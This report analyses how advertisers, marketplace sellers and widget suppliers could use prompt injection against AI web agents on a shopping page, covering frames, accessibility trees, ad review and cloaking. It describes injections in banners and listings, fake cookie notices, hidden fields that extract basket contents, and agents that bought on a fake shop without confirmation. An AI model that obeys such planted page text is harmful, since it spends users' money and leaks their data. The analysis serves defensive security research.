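# Threat models for AI web agents when an advertiser or merchant controls part of the page

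## How a web agent reads a page written by several parties

A web agent is a program in which a language model reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user. Some agents are built into a browser, such as the one in Perplexity's Comet. Others, such as Browser Use, control an ordinary browser from outside. People use them for tasks like filling in forms, booking flights and shopping.

The pages a web agent reads rarely have a single author. A shop's product page can contain the shop's own buttons, a seller's description, customers' reviews, a banner from an advertising network and a chat box from a software company. The agent reads all of it, often while logged in as the user and with access to a saved card. Security researchers therefore ask what somebody who supplies one of those parts could make the agent do. Their answers depend heavily on the threat model, which states what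 they assume that person knows and can change.

### The agent's cycle

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a 1.7-litre kettle for under £40 from an honest shopping site. The agent works in a loop: it receives the current page, chooses an action, carries it out, and receives whatever page results. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, write the choice at step *t* in a form that simplifies to:

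*a*ₜ ~ π( *a*ₜ | *I*, *o*ₜ, *h*ₜ )

Here π is the language model, *I* is the instructions (including the user's task), *o*ₜ is the observation (whatever the model receives of the current page), and *h*ₜ is the history of earlier observations and actions. The model's output *a*ₜ is only a line of text, which the harness (the ordinary code around the model) turns into a real click or keystroke.

In the kettle example, the agent first observes the shop's home page and types "kettle" into the search box. The results page is its second observation. The agent then picks a listing, clicks the purchase button, works through the checkout, and ends with an action that declares the task finished. In *VisualWebArena*, an early benchmark with shopping tasks, Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024) gave their agents only twelve actions, including click, type, scroll, go back and stop. Villa and Tan (2026) point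 out in *Prismata* that the same click command might complete a purchase, reply to a stranger's review or open a sponsored advertisement, depending on which element it names.

An advertiser cannot edit *I* or alter π, but it can influence *o*ₜ, and through it *h*ₜ, since text that the model read at step two may still be in its input at step five. Designs differ in how much of this earlier text they keep. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) keeps only the latest observation and the model's own earlier responses, so an old advertisement can affect later steps only through what the model wrote in those responses. Enomoto and colleagues found that keeping past observations helped most models, which gives developers some reason to retain old page content. With four earlier steps in view, GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort completed 58.8% of tasks, up from 55.8%.

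### What the model receives

The most literal observation an agent can receive is the page's HTML, the code from which the browser builds the page, which is complete and very long. In Enomoto and colleagues' tests on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, HTML observations averaged about 56,700 tokens (word fragments) per step for GPT-5.1, compared with about 6,700 for the accessibility tree.

The accessibility tree is an outline of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. It lists each item with its role, such as button or link, and its name. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives the example of one form field that took over 100 lines of HTML and only a few lines of tree. Written out in the common research format, with an identifier, a role and a name on each line, part of the kettle page might look like this (the lines are invented):

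```
[407] heading "Fast-boil kettle, 1.7 litre"
[409] text    "£34.99"
[412] button  "Buy now"
[415] link    "Descaler tablets, half price today"
[418] link    "Customer reviews (212)"
```

Clicking the element on line 412 spends the user's money, while line 415 is an advertisement from a company with no connection to the shop, but nothing in the notation separates them. On the page itself, the advertisement would probably sit in its own container, but the model may not see that hint. BrowserGym, a research toolkit for running web agents, drops containers that have no properties of their own, and *Region4Web* (2026) notes that grouped content then collapses into flat lists.

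Full markup retains more clues about who wrote each part of the page: the containers, the developer's class names, and the address of any separate frame. These clues depend on each site's habits, though, and they fail when a third party's script writes directly into the shop's own document. Iqbal (2026) writes in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that once software has turned the page into text, an advertisement and the checkout button are "both just text". Browsers restrict what content from one origin may do to content from another, but those rules act on code and do not apply to the text in the model's input.

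The third form is a screenshot. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes a visual agent's typical input as one image composited from all the page's regions, plus a list of clickable items. Each item has a label, a position and a text description, but no field for who supplied it. A person would use a border, a small "Ad" tag or a change of typeface to tell an ad from the rest of the page, and a vision model can too. But the advertiser designs whatever is inside the border and could make it look like a notice from the shop.

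Set-of-Marks is a variant of the screenshot in which software draws a numbered box around every clickable item before taking the picture, and the model answers with a number. Koh and colleagues adapted the technique for web agents because many models of the time were poor at naming exact screen coordinates. On the kettle page, "Buy now" might be 12 and the banner 15. The numbers make clicking easier, but the model can't tell from them who wrote each item.

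No single form of page input has become standard. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans desktop, mobile and web, uses only screenshots for its main results because every platform can supply them. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) uses the browsing component WebSurfer as its example of a tree-based agent, though WebSurfer combines the tree with a set of marks. On WorkArena, a benchmark that runs on workplace software, Enomoto and colleagues found that stronger models did better with full HTML than with the tree. GPT-5.1 rose from 55.8% to 73.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 52.4% to 67.0%, while the small open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6%. The gain may not carry over to shopping sites full of advertising. If developers switch to full HTML anyway, their models will read much more of what outsiders put into the markup, including text that no human visitor sees.

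The form in which an agent reads a page determines which of an attacker's text can reach it. An agent that reads only markup can miss words drawn inside a banner image, and hidden text never reaches an agent that sees only screenshots.

### Who else writes on the page

The first party is the operator of the site the user chose to visit. Anyone else whose content or code appears there is a third party. The Web Almanac (2025), the HTTP Archive project's report on the state of the web, counts content as third-party only if it loads from a different site. Its *Third Parties* chapter, based on a July 2025 crawl, finds at least one third party on 90% or more of pages. The median desktop page makes 83 third-party requests across all sites and 129 among the thousand most visited. The operator did not choose many of these companies, since the typical third party brings in at least one more.

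Iqbal cites slightly older figures, with third parties on 92% of pages and a median of 66 third parties on the top thousand sites. Both match the 2024 edition of the Web Almanac's *Third Parties* chapter. The newer edition reports a marked fall in the number of distinct third parties and a rise in the requests they receive. The actual fall may be smaller, because more third parties now operate behind the first party's own domain name, where the crawler cannot identify them as third parties.

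These counts don't fit the kettle page well. They include fonts and visitor statistics, which add no text for a model to read, and they leave out important contributors. A marketplace seller's description and a customer's review usually load from the shop's own servers, so the Almanac's test counts them as first-party content. Villa and Tan instead sort page content by whether its author is the site's developer, a user, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, or an external party such as an advertiser. This is closer to what an agent's user would want to know.

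Iqbal measured the page's contents more directly. In September 2026 he crawled the landing pages of 1,270 popular sites with software that recorded which script created or changed each element. On average, 22.7% of a page's elements were third-party, and 22.3% on the 95 shopping sites. The browser's standard attribution identified only 10% of elements as third-party and missed 58.7% of those that were, mostly because outside scripts had written them into the site's own document. Iqbal's count includes invisible elements, such as scripts, and any of the site's own elements that an outside script altered, for instance by attaching a click tracker. It also covers only landing pages, while a shopping agent makes its purchases on product and checkout pages. Neither source measures what share of the readable words on those pages comes from third parties.

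### Prompt injection on the kettle page

Prompt injection is text or imagery in the content an agent reads that makes the agent act on someone else's instructions. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four stages: injection, perception, interpretation and execution.

Suppose the company behind the banner on the kettle page wants the sale for itself. Instead of a slogan, it submits an injection, a sentence styled as a shop notice that the listed kettle is no longer available and that automated shoppers should use the banner's link to find the replacement. The harness gathers the page and passes this sentence to the model along with the price and the purchase button. If the model treats the notice as a fact about its task, it outputs a click on item 415 instead of item 412. The harness executes the click, and the agent arrives at the advertiser's site with the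 errand unfinished and the user's card available.

An advertiser or merchant can write to a web agent from its own part of the page without breaking into the site. In cross-site scripting, an older attack, an outsider inserts executable code into an honest page, and sites defend themselves by stripping code from whatever outsiders submit. A plain sentence passes this filter, as Iqbal observes, because it contains no code. It can still cause harm because the agent that reads it has the authority to act for the user, such as by spending the user's money. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses powers it holds on one party's behalf to act for another.

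The possible harm depends on the attacker's goal and on where the agent runs. In Villa and Tan's example, a planted review contains instructions for a shopping agent to post the user's card details as a reply, which is worse for the user than a diverted sale. Shapira and colleagues distinguish between agents that run as extensions in the user's own browser and agents that start in a clean browser or on a remote machine. The first kind inherits the user's open sessions and stored credentials, and the second does not. In every case the model may ignore the planted text, and the experiments aim to measure how often it does.

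### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and which parties the analysis trusts. For the kettle banner, the attacker's goal might be to make a sale or steal a card number. The relevant knowledge is which model the agent runs on, how it observes pages and what the user asked for. The attacker controls the content of one banner, and the analysis trusts the user, the browser, the harness and the shop.

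Researchers make different assumptions about the attacker, even for similar pages. In Shapira and colleagues' work, the attacker can post a comment or place an advertisement, but cannot see what passes between the agent and its model. Villa and Tan's attacker can make similar placements, and may also infer the user's task from web tracking and revise an attack over several rounds. Iqbal's attacker has no special access to the user or the agent, but may run code inside its own frame. Iqbal also assumes that any text the model reads can persuade it. This worst-case assumption is prudent for designing a defence, but a poor basis for estimating how often real advertisements would succeed.

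A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals, such as its numerical weights, and can calculate which small changes to an input will change the output. A black-box attacker lacks this access and must rely on trial or guesswork. An advertiser facing a commercial agent would ordinarily be a black-box attacker, and might see only whether a click arrived.

Studies usually measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of trials that meet the study's own criterion of success. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested an earlier generation of models. In one test environment, the injection succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9 of 104 trials (8.7%) when the model read only the accessibility tree, and in 11 of 105 (10.5%) when it also received a screenshot, a difference well within chance. The benchmark relies on the tree partly because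 injected content then appears in the model's input exactly as the researchers specified it. This is a sensible way to measure a model's susceptibility, but it assumes that the attacker's content reaches the model intact, which someone buying advertising space cannot count on.

A threat model is constrained if it gives the attacker few capabilities and permissive if it gives many. It can be constrained in where the attacker can place content but permissive in what the attacker knows, as when the attacker can fill only one banner but has the agent's weights and the user's exact request.

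Placement is where loose wording does the most damage, because "the attacker controls the page" and "the attacker bought the banner" can both pass for "the attacker controls web content". In the notation above, the observation is a function of several contributions:

*o*ₜ = *f*( *x*shop, *x*seller, *x*reviews, *x*banner )

An attacker who controls the whole page can change any part of it, for example by raising the price on a kettle listing, swapping the labels on two buttons or deleting every cheaper kettle. They may not need prompt injection, because an agent that reasons correctly from false information will still buy the wrong thing. Iqbal recounts a test in which the attacker was the first party, the operator of a fake Walmart shop. Asked to buy a watch, Comet completed the purchase there in some runs without asking for confirmation.

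The advertiser who bought the banner is a bounded-region attacker. It controls only the banner's content, *x*banner, and has to compete with the rest of the page. The listing still shows the £34.99 price, the purchase button still works, and the reviews still describe a kettle that people have recently received. The agent can finish its task without the banner.

An attacker who controls the whole page can do everything that one who buys only a banner can, so the best possible whole-page attack must succeed at least as often as the best possible banner attack. But experiments test particular attacks, which are seldom the best possible, so a success rate measured for a whole-page attack is neither an estimate of a banner attack's success rate nor a reliable upper limit on it.

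## What advertisers, sellers and widget suppliers can change on a page

The way the shop embeds an outsider's material mostly determines how much of the kettle page the outsider can change. A company that supplies a picture and a link controls one rectangle of the page, while a company whose script runs in the shop's own document can change the price, the purchase button and every review. Both count as third parties, and there may be no visible difference between them on the page.

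### The gadget attacker

Long before AI web agents existed, web security researchers used the term "gadget attacker" for an outsider who supplies part of someone else's page. Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008), in *Securing Frame Communication in Browsers*, studied pages that combine material from several sources, such as maps, photo albums and advertisements, and called each embedded piece a gadget. Their basic "web attacker" runs a website and can get other people's browsers to load content from it, which costs very little. For an earlier study, the researchers had bought over 50,000 ad impressions for $30. The gadget attacker can also get an honest site to embed a gadget of the attacker's choice.

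*Towards a Formal Foundation of Web Security* (Akhawe, Barth and colleagues, 2010) puts this attacker into a formal model of the web and loosens the definition. Its gadget attacker can place limited kinds of content on an honest site, which vary by site. A blog might accept a link in a comment, a forum images, and a personalised home page a complete small program. The kettle page accepts a similar range of content, so the gadget attacker is an older form of the bounded-region attacker.

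The older model leaves out deception, however. Barth and colleagues exclude social engineering, and Akhawe and colleagues assume a user who reads the address bar correctly and never mistakes the attacker's site for an honest one. They need an assumption like this because most security mechanisms can't protect a user who will send a password to anyone. But prompt injection works by confusing the language model that reads the page. The older work is still a good guide to what a gadget's code can access, but it doesn't establish whether an agent that reads the gadget is safe.

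### Picture and text ads

An advertiser who fills a slot with a picture or a few lines of text has the least control over the page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a study of security designs for agents that operate computers, describes Google's static banner format, in which the advertiser specifies an image and a hyperlink. The advertiser supplies no code, the picture stays inside its rectangle, and a click leads to the advertiser's address.

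A text ad reaches an agent however the agent observes the page. Agents that take screenshots see the picture in an image ad, while agents that read the accessibility tree get the ad's link and alt text, the written description that browsers pass to screen readers. *DoomArena* (2025), a framework for testing agents against attacks, put its injection in a banner's alt text. The agents it tested read only the tree, so the banner's appearance had no effect.

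An advertiser may not be able to carry out that attack. If the advertiser supplies only an image and a link, the ad server writes the surrounding markup, including any alt text. The *DoomArena* banner better fits an advertiser who can submit markup or whose ad format includes a description field.

A picture can also mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. In the experiments in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, the agents had to deal with cookie notices before they could use a site, so the researchers drew a fake one inside an ad banner. When the agent's program used a vision model to find the cookie notice, the model returned the position of the fake one, and the click took the agent to a page the attacker controlled. The attacker drew only inside the ad space it had bought, and had to predict only that the agent would look for a cookie notice.

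### Ads with code, inside a frame

The same researchers also tested HTML5 banners, in which the advertiser supplies a full snippet of HTML. These ads can animate, respond to the pointer and change their own text after loading. Sites commonly put them in an iframe, a separate document displayed in a rectangle of the page. This practice dates back to at least 2012, when *AdSplit*, a design for separating ads from the phone apps that carry them, used it as a model.

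The protection comes from the same-origin policy. A page's origin consists of its scheme (such as https), host name and port. A script in one frame may read or change the contents of another only if all three match. If the kettle page comes from shop.example and the banner from ads.example, the banner's code cannot read the price, fill in the search box or press "Buy now". Renzulli and Hangl explain in *Controlled Frame*, part of Chrome's developer documentation, that the isolation works in both directions, so the shop's code cannot read or change the banner's contents either.

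A frame from the shop's own origin gives no such protection. Akhawe and colleagues write that all scripts of one origin "share fate", because the browser does not separate them. Whether an ad's iframe protects the page therefore depends on the origin of the document inside it.

Browsers also limit where a frame can draw. The page gives the frame a region of the screen, and the browser stops the frame from drawing outside it, though the page may draw over the frame. Barth and colleagues call this pixel delegation. A banner in a frame therefore cannot cover the real price elsewhere on the page with a false one.

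Navigation was less well protected in 2008. In several browsers, a malicious gadget could send a neighbouring gadget to a look-alike page and collect whatever the user typed there. Barth and colleagues worked with browser makers to adopt a rule that lets a frame navigate only the frames inside it. Browsers often exempted the top-level window from such rules because the address bar shows people where they are, but an agent's observation may not include the address bar.

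A site can restrict a frame further with the sandbox attribute. At its strictest, it stops the framed document from running scripts, submitting forms, opening windows or redirecting the whole page. The site then lists the permissions it wants to restore. An ad with code needs at least permission to run scripts. The site can also let the frame redirect the page only after a click inside the frame. Iqbal points out that browser checks like this assume a person is behind each action, which is no longer true when an agent does the clicking.

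The advertising industry has its own version of the frame, called SafeFrame. *Placement Laundering and the Complexities of Attribution in Online Advertising* (2022) describes it as an iframe with a standard set of functions that the ad and the publisher's page use to exchange information. One of these functions lets the ad request more space than its slot provides, and the page can allow or deny the request.

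SafeFrame confines an ad's code to a frame, but the code can still falsify information inside that frame. In January 2016, malicious code inside Google's version of SafeFrame repeatedly created more frames, each holding an ad. It replaced the functions that code in those frames would use to encode the SafeFrame's address, so that they returned other addresses from a list. The malicious code needed no control over the publisher's document to do this, because it controlled what ran inside its own frame.

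### Listings that the platform draws

A marketplace seller types a title, a description and a price into a form and uploads photographs. The platform stores these and displays them in its own layout. A sponsored card works the same way, except that the seller pays for its placement. The seller cannot run code or choose the card's size, so by the standards of browser security the seller has little power over the page, much like an advertiser with a picture ad.

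An agent, though, receives the seller's text from the shop's origin, inside the shop's document, with no frame around it. Iqbal built an example in which a comparison page shows quotes from four insurers, and one insurer's non-malicious script passes on promotional text from brokers. An attacker who can write only that text, and cannot run code or click anything, adds an instruction for AI assistants to open this insurer's quote. The user had asked for a different insurer, but a conventional planner, which read the whole page, opened the quote named in the instruction.

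In that example, the text arrives through an outside company's script, so software can trace where it came from. Iqbal also considers a version closer to an ordinary marketplace, in which the comparison site's own script fetches and displays the insurers' text, making the entries look like the site's own content. Iqbal suggests marking every script that has received outside data, but did not build this.

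Apart from the technical limits, a listing is also more useful to an attacker than a banner because the platform puts working purchase buttons beside the seller's text, and the user may already be logged in to the shop with a saved card. A click on a banner takes the agent to another site, where it would have to start a purchase from scratch. Developers also can't simply filter listings out, because an agent has to read them in order to shop.

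### Widgets in frames and widgets as scripts

A widget is a component, such as a chat box, map or payment form, that an outside company supplies. *An Empirical Assessment of Security and Privacy Risks of Web based-Chatbots* (2022) lists chatbot services, maps, videos and advertisements as things that iframes contain. A widget in a cross-origin frame, like an ad in one, runs its own code and fills its own rectangle but cannot access the rest of the page.

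An agent can ignore a banner, but the user's task may require a widget, such as a payment form. Iqbal tested a planner on 1,091 ordinary tasks using real pages, with no attack present. For 112 of them, the plan included acting on an element that his software attributed to a third party. In 58 cases the element was a cookie or consent dialog from a specialist company, and in 32 it was an embedded service such as a calendar, video player or translation tool. The software was wrong about the other 22, where the site kept its own files under a second domain name.

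Some widgets arrive as a script that the site loads into its own document, which gives them far more power. Barth and colleagues give the example of Yelp, a review site that used Google Maps to show where restaurants were. Google offered the map as a frame or a script, and Yelp needed the script so that clicking a marker would open Yelp's own reviews. Google's code then ran with Yelp's privileges, so Google could have altered reviews or taken customers' information. Yelp had to trust Google completely, and Barth and colleagues doubted that such trust could extend beyond a few highly respected suppliers.

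Third-party scripts had modified the site's own elements on 836 (65.8%) of the 1,270 landing pages that Iqbal crawled, and on 567 (44.6%) one third party had changed something that belonged to another. Much of this is presumably harmless, such as code that counts clicks, but one record shows a "Buy Now" button that an advertiser's script had created in the site's own document. The browser treats such a button as the site's, as it does most of the third-party elements in the crawl.

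The supplier of a script widget is therefore a whole-page attacker, at least on that page. An advertising network may be one too, because its script may run in the shop's document. If the ads it delivers sit in frames, a company that buys a banner can't rewrite the rest of the page. "A malicious ad" might therefore refer to an attack by the network or a more limited one by the advertiser.

### How agents read cross-origin frames

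The same-origin policy stops code from crossing a frame's boundary, but some current agent harnesses pass text from inside the frame to the model, and others don't.

Some browser tools for agents combine the content of a page and its iframes into one view. Playwright's *Snapshots*, which documents a tool that lets models control a browser, shows a single outline in which an element of the page might have the reference e12 and an element of the first iframe f1e12. The prefix shows that the element is in a frame, but not who owns the frame. According to Browserbase's *Taming iframes*, Stagehand, a framework for building web agents, visits each frame in turn and combines the accessibility trees, including those of frames that the browser runs in separate processes for security. Vercel's agent-browser added support for reading and operating cross-origin frames in March 2026, according to Vercel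 Labs' *vercel-labs/agent-browser v0.22.0*.

Other tools leave frames out unless a developer asks for them. Puppeteer, a widely used library for controlling Chrome, excludes them by default, according to its *SnapshotOptions interface*. Browser Use's *All Parameters* lists cross-origin frame support as off by default. Browser Use also loads the ad blocker uBlock Origin by default, so many banners would never reach the model. Chrome's own agent selectively hides frames whose origins are unrelated to the task, according to Iqbal.

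Developers have a practical reason to include frames, since they often contain payment forms and chat boxes. In *Accessibility Tree Access for ChatKit iframe (E2E Testing Support)*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for help with an automated tester that cannot reach a chat widget in a cross-origin frame. Nous Research's *Browser CDP Supervisor* describes a similar problem with its Hermes agent, which could detect such a frame but could not click or type inside it without a separate debugging connection. Nous Research built a component to maintain those connections.

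Octomind's *cross origin iframes* describes a cruder solution for a testing agent, an optional setting that starts the browser with web security disabled. This lets the agent read the frame, but it can also weaken the barrier between an ad's code and the checkout button. Octomind advises caution with the setting. Browser Use has a comparable setting that is off by default and labeled "not recommended".

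A screenshot shows everything visible on the page, including frames left out of the tree, and an agent that clicks by screen position can click inside them. An experimenter who tests a framed banner on a tree-only agent may record a failure only because the agent never received the text. The same banner could still reach an agent that takes screenshots.

### The confused deputy

The classic confused deputy was a compiler (a program that translates other programs) that had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler was allowed to write to the file and the user was allowed to run the compiler, but nobody had checked whose permission the write relied on.

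A web agent can be a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority for someone else. A banner ad in a frame on a shop's page cannpress the shop's purchase button. But if the ad's text leads the agent to press it, the click comes from the user's browser, in the user's session. The same-origin policy does not block the click because the ad's code never left its frame.

In Iqbal's experiments, a cross-origin frame, which would have stopped a script, gave no measurable protection against text once the harness had merged the frame's text into the page. He took copies of real pages, inserted notes that each asked the agent to click one of the site's own links or buttons, and gave a planner the markup of the whole page at once. The planner followed 75.3% of the notes in the site's own document and 78.3% of those in a cross-origin frame, with about 240 pages in each group. Iqbal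 had told the model to simulate a compromised agent that obeys injected instructions, so these figures don't measure how readily an ordinary model would follow the notes.

The agent can also carry information from the merchant's page into an embedded frame. In another of Iqbal's examples, a checkout page embeds card fields from a payment company in a cross-origin frame. The company learns the amount to charge, but the same-origin policy keeps it from seeing what is in the basket. The company adds an off-screen field to its form and uses placeholder text to request the names of the items. A person would never see this field, but the planner that read the whole page filled it in, along with the card number.

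An agent running in a user's own browser has authority on more than one site. The security company Trail of Bits tested several unnamed agentic browsers. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an agent that read instructions in an outside document, collected the user's name from a site where the user was logged in, and opened a web address containing the name. The instructions were not in an ad, but an ad can also supply text, and the attack required only that the agent read some text and that its browser reuse the user's cookies.

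### Attacks that need the agent

Iqbal uses this idea to limit what he counts as an attack on an agent. The attacker must want something that it cannot achieve with its own capabilities, because otherwise it has no need of the agent. Let *A* be the set of outcomes that the agent's authority can bring about, and *C*(*p*) the set that an outsider in position *p* can bring about alone. A goal *g* then counts if

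*g* ∈ *A* ∖ *C*(*p*)

For a framed ad, *C*(*p*) is small. The ad can fill its rectangle, run code there and offer a link, but it cannot press the shop's purchase button, so getting the agent to press it counts as an attacker goal. For a script widget, *C*(*p*) includes nearly everything the shop's own code can do. The script can press the button, raise the price, swap two listings or read a card number as the user types it into the shop's form. None of these goals counts, because the script can achieve them without the agent. Villa, Tan and colleagues set much the same boundary in *Prismata*. They assume that any script from the attacker stays inside a sandboxed frame, and treat a hostile script on the site's own origin as ordinary cross-site scripting, outside their threat model.

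Threat models should not exclude script widgets altogether, though, because the agent may be able to act outside the shop's origin, where the script cannot. A script on the kettle page cannot read the user's webmail, but an agent in the user's logged-in browser perhaps can. The script also cannot fill in a payment company's cross-origin frame, where the agent types card numbers as part of its task. An attacker who controls the whole shop page would still need the agent for both. Iqbal's analysis covers only the page on which the agent is planning, so it leaves out webmail.

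A fake payment form is harder to classify. The script could cover the real frame with a copy and wait for someone to type in a card number. This attack depends on deceiving whoever fills in the form, but it works on human customers too. An agent adds to the danger only if it is easier to fool than the person it replaces.

A supplier might also prefer a sentence to a script when either would work, because an investigator can find code that presses purchase buttons, while a sentence in a chat box might leave only a purchase that looks like the agent's mistake. The rule doesn't account for this advantage. That seems acceptable for measuring what agents newly make possible, but a shop deciding whom to trust would want to consider this advantage.

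The rule works best when researchers apply it to the attacker's position and goal together. If they let the attacker rewrite a shop's page and then count wrong purchases at that shop, they are mostly counting harm that a script could have done without an agent.

The table gives the limits of each position in a browser with its normal security settings.

| Position | What it can display | Runs code? | Draws outside its area? | Which observations receive it |
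|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static image or text ad | A picture or a few lines of text, with a link | No | No | Text in all forms; pictures in screenshots; any alt text in markup and tree. If the ad sits in a cross-origin frame, markup and tree depend on the harness |
| Ad with code in a cross-origin frame | Anything inside its frame, and it can change after loading | Yes, in its own origin | Only if the page grants more space | Screenshots, for visible content; markup and tree if the harness includes such frames |
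| Sponsored card or seller listing | Text and photographs in the platform's layout | No | No | Text in all forms; words inside photographs only in screenshots |
| Widget in a cross-origin frame | Anything inside its frame, including forms that the task may require | Yes, in its own origin | Only if the page grants more space | Screenshots, for visible content; markup and tree if the harness includes such frames |
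| Widget loaded as a script in the site's document | Anything on the page | Yes, with the site's privileges | Yes; it can cover or remove other parties' frames but not edit their contents | All forms |

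## What ad review and delivery systems let through

Suppose the company behind the kettle-page banner has designed an ad that falsely says the kettle is no longer available. In experiments such as *DoomArena*, researchers insert an ad like this into a test page directly. On the open web, the company would have to get the ad through an advertising platform's review, win an auction for the space, and then rely on an ad server to deliver it intact.

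### Review

According to Google's *About the ad review process*, review starts automatically when an advertiser creates or edits an ad. It covers the headline, description, keywords, images, video and destination (the page that a click opens). Google completes most reviews within one business day.

Software does much of the ad review. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* describes models that consider the account's age and the campaign's pattern as well as the ad itself, so the same banner might pass when an established retailer submits it and fail when a day-old account does. By the end of 2025, Google was instantly reviewing most new Responsive Search Ads, the text ads it assembles from headlines and descriptions that advertisers supply. It planned to extend this to more formats in 2026. A language model may now review an ad before any person sees it, which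 gives scammers a reason to tailor their ads to the model.

### Rules on deceptive ads

The false kettle notice would break Google's *Misleading ad design* policy, which bans ads that look like dialog boxes, menus, or warnings and error messages from the system or site. The policy also bans close buttons and text boxes that don't work, and transparent backgrounds, which could help an ad blend into the page. The fake cookie notice in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* would break the same rules, and a reviewer who looked at the picture would probably spot it.

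Google's *Update to the Misrepresentation* (2024) later tightened the policy on buttons, restricting image ads from January 2025 if they have standalone buttons that are out of proportion to the rest of the ad or don't make clear what they do. Other companies have similar rules. *Prohibited practices for advertising*, from MGID, a network that supplies native ads (ads styled to match the site around them), forbids misleading imitations of system notifications, chat messages and buttons. AppLovin's *Misleading or Deceptive Claims* lists imitation system notifications and close buttons that do nothing.

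A separate Google policy, *Evasive ad content*, prohibits manipulating an ad's text, images, video or domain to avoid detection. An earlier wording, in *Abusing the ad network*, gave invisible Unicode characters as an example. Google's current rules on misleading design and evasion do not mention text addressed to AI agents, but their lists of examples are not exhaustive, so Google could probably treat such text as a violation.

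An attacker could learn what passes Google's ad review by repeatedly editing an ad before Google suspends the account. Google warns an advertiser at least seven days before suspending an account for misleading design or evasive content. The advertiser can edit the ad during that time, and Google reviews it again, typically within 24 to 48 hours.

### Enforcement figures

Google blocked or removed over 8.3 billion ads in 2025 and suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. It linked 602 million of those ads and 4 million of the accounts to scams. EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* reports that blocked ads rose 63% from 2024, while account suspensions fell 36%. Google also says it made 80% fewer incorrect suspensions, which may explain part of the drop in suspensions.

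Most of these ads were unrelated to deceiving an agent. Google counted 755 million violations of its rules on personalised advertising and 373 million involving trademarks. The categories closest to an attack on an agent are abuse of the ad network, at 1.29 billion, and misrepresentation, at 421.5 million. One ad can appear in several categories.

Google also reports that it stopped over 99% of the blocked ads before anyone saw them. This still leaves up to 83 million ads that people may have seen. The percentage also excludes every ad that Google failed to catch. If *B* is the number of violating ads caught before they ran, *A* the number caught afterwards and *M* the number never caught, then

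reported share = *B* / (*B* + *A*)

share of all violating ads stopped in time = *B* / (*B* + *A* + *M*)

Nobody outside Google can calculate the second share, because *M* is unknown. The second share can't be higher than the first, and could be much lower if many violating ads go unnoticed.

The figures also don't give the rate at which a web agent would encounter a malicious ad. Calculating it would require knowing how many times malicious ads appeared and how many times all ads appeared, and Google's report contains neither number. Google counts an ad it removed after ten views the same as one it removed after a million.

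Even a very strict review might not stop an attacker who keeps submitting new versions of an ad, because only one has to pass. If each version had an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one of 100 would get through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, since Google looks for links between accounts and prohibits advertisers from opening new ones after a suspension.

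### Cloaking

The reviewer may also see different content from visitors. Google's *Circumventing systems* defines cloaking as showing different content to different people, or to Google, to hide violations of its rules. Its example is an advertiser who shows Google a page selling clothing but shows customers one selling guns.

An advertiser can show ad reviewers a different page from the one visitors see, a practice called cloaking, because its own server chooses what to send each time a browser requests the landing page. The server might recognise the reviewer's software by its network address and send it a legitimate kettle shop page, while sending other visitors a scam. The advertiser can also use a redirect, since many ad links pass through a click tracker, a service that records the click before sending the visitor on, and the advertiser may be able to change the tracker's destination.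 Google's *Clarification to Circumventing Systems Policy (December 2022)* (2022) confirms that using a tracker to send people to malicious sites counts as cloaking. Google suspends accounts without warning for cloaking.

How much an advertiser can cloak depends on what it still controls after review. If the platform stores the banner's picture, the advertiser can't swap it but can still change the page the ad links to. If the ad contains code, the code might display different text on different visits. MGID forbids changing content after approval, which suggests that advertisers try it.

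Cloakers could also target web agents. A server that detected an agent could send it a page containing an injection, and send people and reviewers a clean one. Google relies partly on users' reports to find ads that slip through, and people who saw the clean page would have nothing to report. An agent running in the user's own browser would be harder to single out, because its requests look much like the user's.

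### Auction and delivery

Once an ad passes review, it can compete for space. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Empowered Real-Time Bidding for Online Advertisement Auctioning* (Tang and Yu, 2022) describes how this works in an open auction. When someone opens a page, an ad exchange sends details of the page and the visitor to bidding platforms that act for advertisers. Each platform calculates a bid, the exchange picks a winner, and the site displays the winning ad. The auction usually takes less than 100 milliseconds, so nobody at the kettle shop could look at the banner before it appears.

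The bid request includes the page's address and the visitor's IP address, which could help an attacker guess what an agent is doing. Pay-per-click pricing may also favour the attacker, who pays nothing for agents that ignore its banner.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ads bought through exchanges from ads the site controls. An ad bought through an exchange can appear on a site without the site's direct approval. When a site sells a banner directly or runs a native ad, it chooses, approves or integrates the content itself. That approval may be weaker in practice if a network such as MGID moderates the ads for the site.

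Graf and colleagues studied whether attackers could use ads to plant text in language models' training data. They loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser and found 40,746 ad units, of which 75.9% were filled cross-origin frames. Another 5.6% had text in the page's own document, but none of it came from an advertiser. About two-thirds of that text was topic links that Google generates when no ad fills the space, and the rest was stray code.

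An agent whose harness leaves out cross-origin frames would therefore have received almost no advertiser-written text from exchange ads on those pages. The result doesn't cover direct-sold and native ads, which Graf and colleagues excluded, and it may not hold for shops because the pages were a sample of the general web. Still, an experiment that writes an exchange ad's text directly into the page's own document is testing an unusual case. That setup is more realistic for a native ad. An attacker who wants to avoid the frame may therefore have to submit the ad to closer scrutiny by the site.

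### Resizing and recompression

An ad server may resize an uploaded picture to fit the slot and compress it again to save bandwidth. Both steps can destroy fine detail, but they have little effect on a sentence in large letters.

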